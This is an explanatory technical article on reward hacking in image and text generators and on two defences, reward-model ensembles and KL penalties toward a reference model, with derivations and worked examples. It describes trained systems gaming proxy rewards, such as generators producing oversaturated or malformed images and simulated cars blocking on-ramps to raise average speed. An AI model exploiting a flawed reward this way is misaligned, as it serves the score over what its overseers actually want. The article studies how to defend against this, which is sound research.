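# Reward-Model Ensembles and Reference Penalties as Defences Against Reward Hacking in Generative Models

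## How generators are trained on preferences, and the two defences

Developers usually train an image, video, speech or text generator in two stages. They first fit it to a very large collection of existing material, until its outputs resemble that material. Then they push it toward the outputs people like best. Paying people to judge every output during this second stage would be too expensive, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and train the generator to score well on the predictions.

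The reward model's predictions are a proxy for what people want, and some of them are wrong. Enough optimisation against these predictions tends to push a generator toward outputs that the reward model overrates. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the true reward, which reflects what people actually want, stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

Developers commonly use two defences against reward hacking. One is to train several reward models and combine their scores, on the theory that if one model badly overrates an output, the others will score it more accurately. The other is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from a reference model, usually the generator before reward training. Some training runs use both.

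### From human choices to a score

Training on preferences starts with a set of comparisons. In each, an annotator sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the output they prefer. *ImageReward* (2023) used 137,000 such choices by experts to build an early general-purpose reward model for images.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In the form that *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives for image generators, the probability that people prefer output $a$ to output $b$ for prompt $c$ is

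$$P(a \succ b \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(a,c)}}{e^{r(a,c)} + e^{r(b,c)}} = \sigma\big(r(a,c) - r(b,c)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$.

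The formula assumes that a preference depends only on the quality of each image taken alone. As *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, this assumption lets a reward model score a single image without comparing it to another. The formula also uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a given prompt changes no predicted choice. The comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the scale, which is harmless for one reward model but causes trouble in an ensemble.

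A bigger problem is that a reward model may be accurate on only some of the samples a generator can produce. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes most vision reward models as accurate only near real data, so a higher score need not mean a better sample. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar problem in text. For a summarisation task, the researchers trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human comparisons, varying only the random seeds (five for pretraining, five for fine-tuning). On new examples from the same source as the training data, the mid-sized models were nearly equally accurate, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when reward models picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, a procedure known as best-of-n, two models from different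 pretraining runs chose different summaries more than half the time. Agreement fell further once reinforcement learning had moved the generator away from its starting point.

The human comparisons don't determine how to score outputs unlike the ones people compared. The generator is then trained to produce high-scoring outputs, and many of the highest scores go to unfamiliar ones.

### Making an image in steps

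A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In its original training, developers take a real image, mix in a random amount of noise, and train a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, $x_T$. The network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler uses the prediction to compute the centre of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, from which it draws a slightly cleaner image, $x_{T-1}$. After $T$ rounds, the result is a finished image, $x_0$.

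Many recent image and video generators use flow matching instead. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing a straight line between a real image $x_0$ and a noise image $x_1$, with $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$. The network learns to predict the velocity along the line, $x_1 - x_0$, and generation follows that velocity backwards from noise to image. The only randomness is in the initial noise, so the same noise always gives the same image.

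Reinforcement learning trains a system to make sequences of decisions that earn a reward, and step-by-step generation fits this framework well. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stated the goal as maximising the average reward of finished images over a set of prompts. Liu and colleagues match each part of the generation process to a reinforcement learning term. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, cleaner image. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the generator's probability distribution over that next image. The reward model scores only the finished image, and every earlier step earns zero.

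What makes this workable is that each step has a probability with a known formula. The log-probability of a whole path from noise to image is the sum over its steps, and a standard identity turns this into a training signal:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0,c)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) \,\big].$$

In words: sample some images, score them, and adjust the generator's weights $\theta$ so that the paths to high-scoring images become more probable.

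GRPO, the version most common in recent image work, replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside a group. The generator produces several images for one prompt, and image $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the steps behind above-average images and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on how much any one update is rewarded for changing these probabilities. Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 get the same advantages, although their scores are nearly identical. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this magnification of negligible differences among the causes of reward hacking in image generators.

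GRPO needs random variation to learn from, but a flow model has almost none. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at every step and correct the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of images at each step stays the same. The reward rose slowly when they added very little noise, and when they added far too much, the images degraded until the reward was zero.

Reward backpropagation uses the gradient of the reward model's score, which can be computed because the reward model is a neural network. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule carries it back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL, the fine-tuning method published with the ImageReward model, uses this approach, as does the later method DRaFT. GRPO, by contrast, uses only the score itself, so it can also train on scores that have no derivative,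 such as a count of the objects in a picture or the spelling errors on a painted sign.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, relay a hypothesis from earlier work that backpropagation is more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because it has direct access to the reward's gradient. That seems plausible, since the gradient leads toward whatever raises the score, even when that exploits a flaw in the reward. But Hong and colleagues found in their own experiments that reinforcement learning without reward gradients also leads to reward hacking.

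### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over all possible randomised policies, a proxy meets this standard only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy is the true reward on a different scale.

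Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable definition, which measures everything against a base policy. In the present setting that is the reference model. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average true reward of a generator $\pi$, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. The proxy must first correlate positively with the true reward on the reference model's own outputs. It is then hackable if

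$$J(\pi^*, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi^* \text{ that maximises } J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

That is, the generator that scores highest on the proxy scores lower on the true reward than the generator the developers started with. The correlation condition rules out trivial cases, such as training on the true reward with its sign flipped, which would also give bad results but doesn't use a proxy in any ordinary sense.

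One of their examples comes from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, and the two correlate under normal driving. When the cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic ran freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

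*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Experimenters often use an even looser definition. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses "overoptimisation" for true performance that improves for a while and then regresses, which may or may not be reward hacking in the formal sense. For example, a generator that loses half of its gain has overoptimised, but it still beats its reference model, so it has not hacked the reward by the formal definition.

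In images, the symptoms of reward hacking are often easy to see and depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in turn. With HPS, a model of human aesthetic preference, the pictures became vivid and then oversaturated. When the reward was an object detector or a model that checks the image against the prompt, scenes shrank to a few plain objects. Every reward also produced malformed structures, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

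Backgrounds can disappear as well. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats white backgrounds as a sign of hacking, and Wang and colleagues report some entirely blank images.

Reward hacking can also make a generator's images look alike. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, another model of human preference, with no reference penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. *PRDP* (2024) reports a similar result for an earlier method, using an aesthetic predictor that takes no account of the prompt as the reward. Without a penalty, the method ended up making similar images for all 45 prompts, which were animal names.

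Sameness, unlike the other symptoms, arises because average reward is highest when the generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring image for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore describe collapse as a structural tendency of pure reward maximisation. It would happen even with a flawless reward model, so better scores for individual images, from an ensemble or anything else, cannot fix it on their own.

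### Combining several reward models

An ensemble combines its members' scores for an output, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, into one score. Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules for combining them. Suppose five reward models score two images. Image A gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 from four of them, and 4.0 from the fifth, which has a blind spot. Image B gets 1.3 from all five.

| Rule | Combined reward | Image A | Image B |
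|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Median | middle value of $r_1,\dots,r_k$ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\text{mean}(r) - \text{std}(r)$ | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The mean still ranks A first. Coste and colleagues note that averaging is not a conservative objective, because one member that overestimates can pull the result up however accurate the others are. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate, though its caution can reduce performance. Their spread penalty subtracts the variance, instead of the standard deviation, times an adjustable weight. With a weight of 0.5, image A would get 0.88. If all five members made the same error and gave A a 4.0, every rule in the table would return 4.0.

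The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of the scores open, which can distort an ensemble's minimum. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, it supplies the minimum every time, and the ensemble is effectively just that one model. The median has a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point by adding a small term to the reward model's training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

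Researchers use "ensemble" for different things. Coste and colleagues train copies of one reward model on identical data with different random seeds, so disagreement between the copies is a rough measure of uncertainty. In image work, the members often measure different qualities. Hong and colleagues, for example, pair HPS with an object detector. Two such scores can differ because a picture is attractive but shows the wrong number of dogs, so a difference between them is little evidence that either is wrong.

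### Penalising distance from a reference model

The reference penalty leaves the reward alone and changes the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β, which some papers write as λ or α, sets how strongly the generator is penalised for departing from the reference model. The average here is over the trained generator's samples, which makes this the reverse KL; the forward KL averages over samples from the reference model or from data.

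The best possible generator under this objective has an exact formula, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give for diffusion models. It takes a few lines to derive. Put both terms under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right] = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

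The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$ (an integral, for images), and name the result

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

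The ideal result is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to produce an ordinary picture than a garish one, and the reward model scores the garish one a point higher. At β = 0.5, the reweighting multiplies the garish picture's odds by $e^2$, about 7, so the ordinary picture is still 135 times more likely. At β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the garish picture becomes 22 times more likely than the ordinary one. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring output.

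The formula does not distinguish reward earned by real merit from reward caused by the reward model's errors. The penalty relies on most of these errors occurring in outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the KL penalty does not address reward errors directly, and that developers want the generator to depart from the reference model wherever they can be confident of an improvement. They regard better reward models as a complement to the penalty.

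For step-by-step generators the penalty is cheap to compute. Once the sampler adds noise, each step of the trained generator and of the reference model is a Gaussian with the same spread, and Liu and colleagues show that the KL divergence between them reduces to

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t},$$

the squared distance between the centres of the two distributions, divided by twice the variance of the noise in that step. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) credits the penalty with a second benefit besides discouraging reward hacking: it limits how much the generator forgets of its original training.

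### Standing in for the true reward

No one can observe the true reward directly, so every test of a defence needs a substitute.

In proofs, theorists assume a "gold" reward. The ensemble results in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for instance, assume that this reward is bounded and that the proxy rewards have a certain relation to it. The conclusions hold exactly under these assumptions, but nobody can check whether the assumed relation is true of a real reward model.

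In controlled experiments, a larger reward model often stands in for the human. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to label the comparisons for training much smaller proxies (7 million to 1.3 billion parameters), and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With the larger model, they can score every output and plot the whole rise and fall in its score. However, the larger model has exploitable errors of its own. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a language model on theirs because they found that enough optimisation could hack it. The larger model may also share the proxies' mistakes if it learned from the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as a second judge.

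Image researchers mostly rely on held-out metrics, which are automatic scores not used in training. Liu and colleagues tracked four measures of image quality and preference: Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Hong and colleagues later tested these four and other metrics on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible structural flaw. With ties counted as half, Aesthetic Score scored the sound image higher 42% of the time, DeQA 51%, ImageReward 68% and UnifiedReward 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores might therefore hardly change even if a generator filled its pictures with extra limbs.

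Held-out metrics can also resemble the training reward too closely. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty, measured quality held up while variety collapsed, and they suspect this is because the metrics overlap with PickScore. To avoid this problem, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) discards any comparison in which the metric and the reward use the same or closely related image encoders. It compares generators at equal reward and measures drift and diversity over 64 images per prompt.

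Human votes are the most direct measure of what people prefer. Ye and colleagues collected ten thousand double-blind judgements of generated videos and images, and found cases in which voters preferred the untrained model even though the trained one had the higher reward. But votes are expensive and noisy. According to Coste and colleagues, annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. A voter who sees one pair at a time also cannot notice that a generator keeps making the same video.

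## What can be proved about averaging reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ from model to model but not the errors they share. The benefit is easy to calculate for a fixed set of outputs, but harder once a generator trains on the average, because training favours the outputs that the average overrates.

### Independent and shared error

Take one prompt, and write the score that reward model $j$ gives to output $x$ as

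$$r_j(x) = r^*(x) + c(x) + u_j(x),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $c$ is the shared error, and $u_j$ is the model's own error. Assume that the errors average zero over the outputs, which costs nothing because a constant offset changes no ranking, and that $c$ and the $u_j$ are uncorrelated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one model's total error and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two models. Only $c$ is common to both, so $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ models leaves $c$ as it was and divides the variance of the individual errors by $n$:

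$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, averaging five models with independent errors ($\rho = 0$) gives an error variance of 0.2. With $\rho = 0.5$, the variance is 0.6 for five models and 0.505 for a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.5 however many models are averaged.

Put another way, $n$ correlated models are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates this number at about 1.5 for four text reward models from three model families. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.55, at which any number of similar models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The estimate is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another reward model, and they prove that independent noise in the comparison model is indistinguishable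 from an error shared by the whole ensemble. The true figure could therefore be higher than 1.5, or it could be lower if the comparison model shares some of the four models' errors.

### What a flawed proxy costs after training

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, works out how reward errors affect the trained generator. The starting point is the reweighting formula from the previous section, in which each output's weight is

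$$w_r(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

These weights average one over the reference model's outputs. The true reward gained by training on any reward $r$ is therefore a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* w_r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r^*, w_r).$$

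In words, training helps to the extent that the outputs it makes more likely really are better.

Now apply the formula twice, once to the true reward and once to a proxy $\tilde r = r^* + \varepsilon$ with error $\varepsilon$, and subtract. The true reward lost by training on the proxy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\tilde r}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(r^*,\; w_{r^*}\left(1 - \frac{e^{\varepsilon/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]}\right)\right).$$

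The error enters only through $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. If the error is the same for every output, the fraction equals one and there is no loss. If it varies between outputs, a small β magnifies the variation.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of a reference model's images are ordinary (true reward 0), 9% are good (true reward 1) and 1% are flawed (true reward −1), so the average true reward is 0.08. The proxy scores every image correctly except the flawed ones, which it gives a 2. The table shows the average true reward after exact training.

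| β | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the mean of five models, one with the proxy's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.70 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, training on the proxy still improves on the reference model. At β = 0.5, the result is slightly worse than the reference, and at β = 0.25, about 84% of the images are flawed. When only one reward model in five has the flaw, the average gives flawed images a score of −0.4, and almost all the damage disappears.

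The loss can't exceed the range of the true reward, which is 2 in this example. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, but only the weights grow that way. Errors do damage when they raise the scores of bad outputs relative to good ones, so even large errors can be harmless. For example, a proxy equal to $2r^*$ is badly wrong about most outputs, but training on it has the same effect as halving β, which raises the true reward and moves the generator further from the reference model.

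### Training on the average of many models

To get from one proxy to an ensemble, Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the difference between generators trained on any two rewards, $r$ and $s$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r^*]\big| \le C_\beta \cdot \mathrm{sd}(r^*) \cdot \|r - s\|, \qquad C_\beta \le \frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}.$$

Here $\|r-s\|$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two scores on the reference model's outputs, $\mathrm{sd}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of the true reward on those outputs, and $B$ is the largest absolute score either reward can give. The proof expresses the difference as a covariance, bounds it by the product of two standard deviations, and then tracks how the weights change as $s$ turns gradually into $r$.

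Suppose that each member of an ensemble is an independent draw from one training process, such as the same recipe run with a new random seed. Let $\bar r$ be the average score over all the models that the process could produce. The members' deviations from $\bar r$ are independent, so the mean squared distance between the ensemble's average and $\bar r$ is $1/n$ of that for a single model, and the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. By the bound, the gap in true reward between a generator trained on the ensemble and one trained on $\bar r$ shrinks at the same rate.

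Adding members therefore brings the generator closer to the one that $\bar r$ would produce. That generator is the right one only if $\bar r = r^*$, that is, if the training process is unbiased. The difference $\bar r - r^*$ is the shared error $c$ from the variance formula. If annotators tend to favour long answers whatever their content, every model trained on their choices will tend to favour length, and so will $\bar r$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this explanation for the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles of text reward models.

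The assumption of independent draws fits an ensemble of random seeds fairly well, but averaging removes only the random errors that members don't share. Most seed ensembles train all members on one dataset, so random errors from the choice of seed average out, but those from the dataset become part of $\bar r$ and remain however many seeds are added. Both would average out if each member trained on fresh comparisons.

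The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't bound them. When one output wins every comparison with another, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores widens. Developers can clip the scores, but the guarantee then depends on the clipping threshold.

A bigger problem is the constant $C_\beta$. For scores between −1 and 1, its upper limit is 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. If the true reward also lies between −1 and 1, two generators can differ by at most 2 in average true reward, so a bound above 2 adds no information. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a single model typically lies 0.5 from $\bar r$. Getting the bound below 2 then takes 187 members at β = 0.5 and more than $10^{17}$ at β = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and five models were plenty in the invented example. Still, the guarantee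 is weakest at small β, where training optimises the reward most strongly and reward hacking is most likely.

Finally, the theorem describes a generator that optimises its objective exactly, which the usual training methods don't do. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common methods, GRPO, PPO and DPO, earned substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at every KL divergence they tested. Only best-of-n came near it. The theorem makes it plausible that averaging helps, but they ran no experiments on ensembles, so their work doesn't show how much it helps in a real training run.

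### Why the highest scores tend to be overestimates

The highest of several scores is usually biased upward, even when each score is unbiased. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with a learner that estimates the values of several options from past data and chooses among them. If all the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the luckiest data. It is often an option that appears only a few times in the data, since its estimate can be furthest from the true value. The choice and the error depend on the same data, so the learner picks an option partly because of its error. Jin, Yang and Wang call this spurious correlation.

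The effect grows with the amount of search. If 16 outputs are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the top score is too high by 1.8 on average. With 100 outputs, it is too high by 2.5. For best-of-n with $K$ candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the averaged error, or a somewhat larger number if the error is not normally distributed.

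An ensemble lowers $v$, but extra search can cancel the gain. At $\rho = 0.5$, going from one model to five cuts $v$ from 1 to 0.6, but drawing about 100 candidates instead of 16 returns the bound to its single-model value. With infinitely many members, it takes 256 candidates. Training a generator is harder to analyse than drawing from a fixed one, because the generator changes in response to the scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each adaptation, and they note that this condition can fail during training.

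They also tested ensembles on 120 school mathematics problems, using a small language model that rarely solved them and picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. The average of five reward models inflated the chosen answer's score by 0.107 less than single models did, but it picked a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often.

### Subtracting the spread or taking the minimum

Averaging doesn't stop a generator from favouring outputs whose scores are uncertain. A conservative objective does this by replacing each score with a lower bound on the true reward. Suppose that $\hat r$ is an estimated reward and that a penalty $\Gamma(x)$ is at least as large as the error $|\hat r(x) - r^*(x)|$ for every output. Let $\hat x$ be the output that maximises $\hat r - \Gamma$, and $x^*$ the truly best output. Then

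$$r^*(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat x) - \Gamma(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat r(x^*) - \Gamma(x^*) \;\ge\; r^*(x^*) - 2\,\Gamma(x^*).$$

If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward model's error, the loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best output. This bound no longer depends on how many bad outputs the reward model overrates, or by how much. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same factor of two for sequences of decisions.

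Such a penalty can matter a lot when the data are uneven. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which a single comparison can distort the ordinary reward estimate, leaving an average loss above 0.1, while the error of a pessimistic estimate shrinks to zero. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove a similar result for DPO and related methods, which train the generator directly on the comparisons. If a poor option wins its only comparison by luck, these methods can lose more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best option is well covered. The chance of this is at least 10%, however large the dataset.

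Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the opposite case, in which a good but rarely compared option loses by chance and training then makes it less likely. Lower bounds do not help here, because if few comparisons cover the best output, $\Gamma(x^*)$ is large and the guarantee is weak. A conservative objective protects a generator from bad novel outputs but also discounts good ones.

Where should the penalty come from? Statistical theory can supply it for a single reward model: *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates a lower confidence limit for each score, and proves that best-of-n with this limit has a loss that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Ensembles use the disagreement among members instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty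 in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing so are versions of one formula,

$$\tilde r(x) = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-r_i(x)/\beta}\right).$$

The formula is derived from a hypothetical adversary who can shift probability toward the more pessimistic members, subject to a KL penalty scaled by β. When β is very large, the adversary can shift very little and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it gives exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, the mean with a penalty for spread. Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the strength of the reference penalty for simplicity, though the two need not match. With that choice, the formula becomes more cautious as the reference penalty weakens.

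In the previous section's example, four reward models scored an image at about 1 and a fifth scored it at 4.0, while all five scored a rival image at 1.3. The formula gives the disputed image 1.53 at β = 10, 1.21 at β = 1 and 1.00 at β = 0.1, so it falls below its rival as β decreases. The version for normal distributions gives −7.4 at β = 0.1, far below any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few scores. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71% for five members.

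None of this makes the result a valid lower bound, because every member may still overestimate the same output. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can be made unlikely in a simple setting. The method splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one member on each. Each member is a language model that implies a reward. If one response beats another in $w$ of $m$ comparisons, the member estimates its chance of winning as $w/(m+2)$, which is deliberately a little low. The probability that all $L$ members overestimate that chance is at most $e^{-2L/7}$, or 24% for five members and 6% for ten.

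The bound has to hold for every prompt and every pair of responses at once, which takes many more ensemble members. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires 67 members. Barla and colleagues used two to four in their experiments. Adding members leaves each one with a smaller share of the data to learn from, so under the theory the best ensemble is the smallest that secures the lower bound. The proof also assumes a finite list of prompts and responses and relies on counts of how often each pair appears. An image generator almost never produces the same picture twice, so there are no comparable counts for images.

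The proof also covers a spread penalty. The smallest of any $L$ numbers lies at most $\sqrt{L-1}$ standard deviations below their mean, so subtracting that many standard deviations from the mean is at least as cautious as taking the minimum. For two to four members, the required weight is between 1 and 1.7. Barla and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 worked better in practice, but this is far less cautious than the rule they could prove safe.

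### When the members agree and are wrong

Training each reward model on separate data protects against sampling error, but not against a bias shared by all the data. If annotators consistently overrate a certain kind of output, every part of the data carries that bias, and even the minimum of the models' scores is an overestimate for such outputs.

Disagreement is a poor warning sign in this case. In the model with shared and individual errors, the expected variance among the members' scores is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(n-1)/n$. For five members with $\sigma = 1$:

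| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance among the members' scores | Error variance of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The two variances always add up to $\sigma^2$, so as the errors become more alike, the penalty for spread shrinks while the error it should guard against grows.

No way of combining the members' scores can remove an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function $h(x)$ that averages zero over the outputs, adding it to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error. This changes the true reward but leaves every score the same. So no calculation from the scores alone can determine whether the members agree on an output because it is good or because they all overrate it.

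Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality are enough to recover the true pattern of errors if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They tried to turn this into a guarantee for the mathematics problems, using an answer key as one of the measures. The bounds they computed from 80 pairs of answers were valid but too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

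## What can be proved about penalising departure from a reference model

A reference penalty can limit the damage even when all the reward models share an error, because it does not depend on their scores. It penalises any output that the reference model rarely produces. How well this works depends on how much the proxy reward overrates those outputs and on how the penalty measures rarity.

### One flawed image

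Suppose the reference model produces a certain flawed image once in 1,000 samples, and the proxy reward scores it 5 points above every other image, all of which score the same. By the reweighting formula, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flawed image by $e^{5/\beta}$. At β = 1 the factor is 148, and the image's share of the output rises to about 13%, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.5 nats. At β = 0.5 the factor is 22,000, the share is about 96%, and the divergence is about 6.4 nats.

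At β = 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2 points, but the flawed images score 4.8 points higher on the proxy reward, so departing from the reference model still raises the penalised reward by 1.6 points.

Now average five reward models, some of which overrate the flawed image by 5 points while the others score it like any other image.

| Models that overrate the image | Excess in the average score | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
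|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 2% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 13% | 96% |

Only the ratio of the excess to β matters here, so when one model in five has the flaw, averaging suppresses the flawed image exactly as much as a fivefold increase in β would. But increasing β also reduces the boost that training gives to better images. Suppose all five models correctly give a better image one extra point. Averaging preserves that point, so at β = 1 training multiplies the image's odds by 2.7. With a single reward model and β = 5, the flawed image would be just as rare, but training would multiply the better image's odds by only 1.2.

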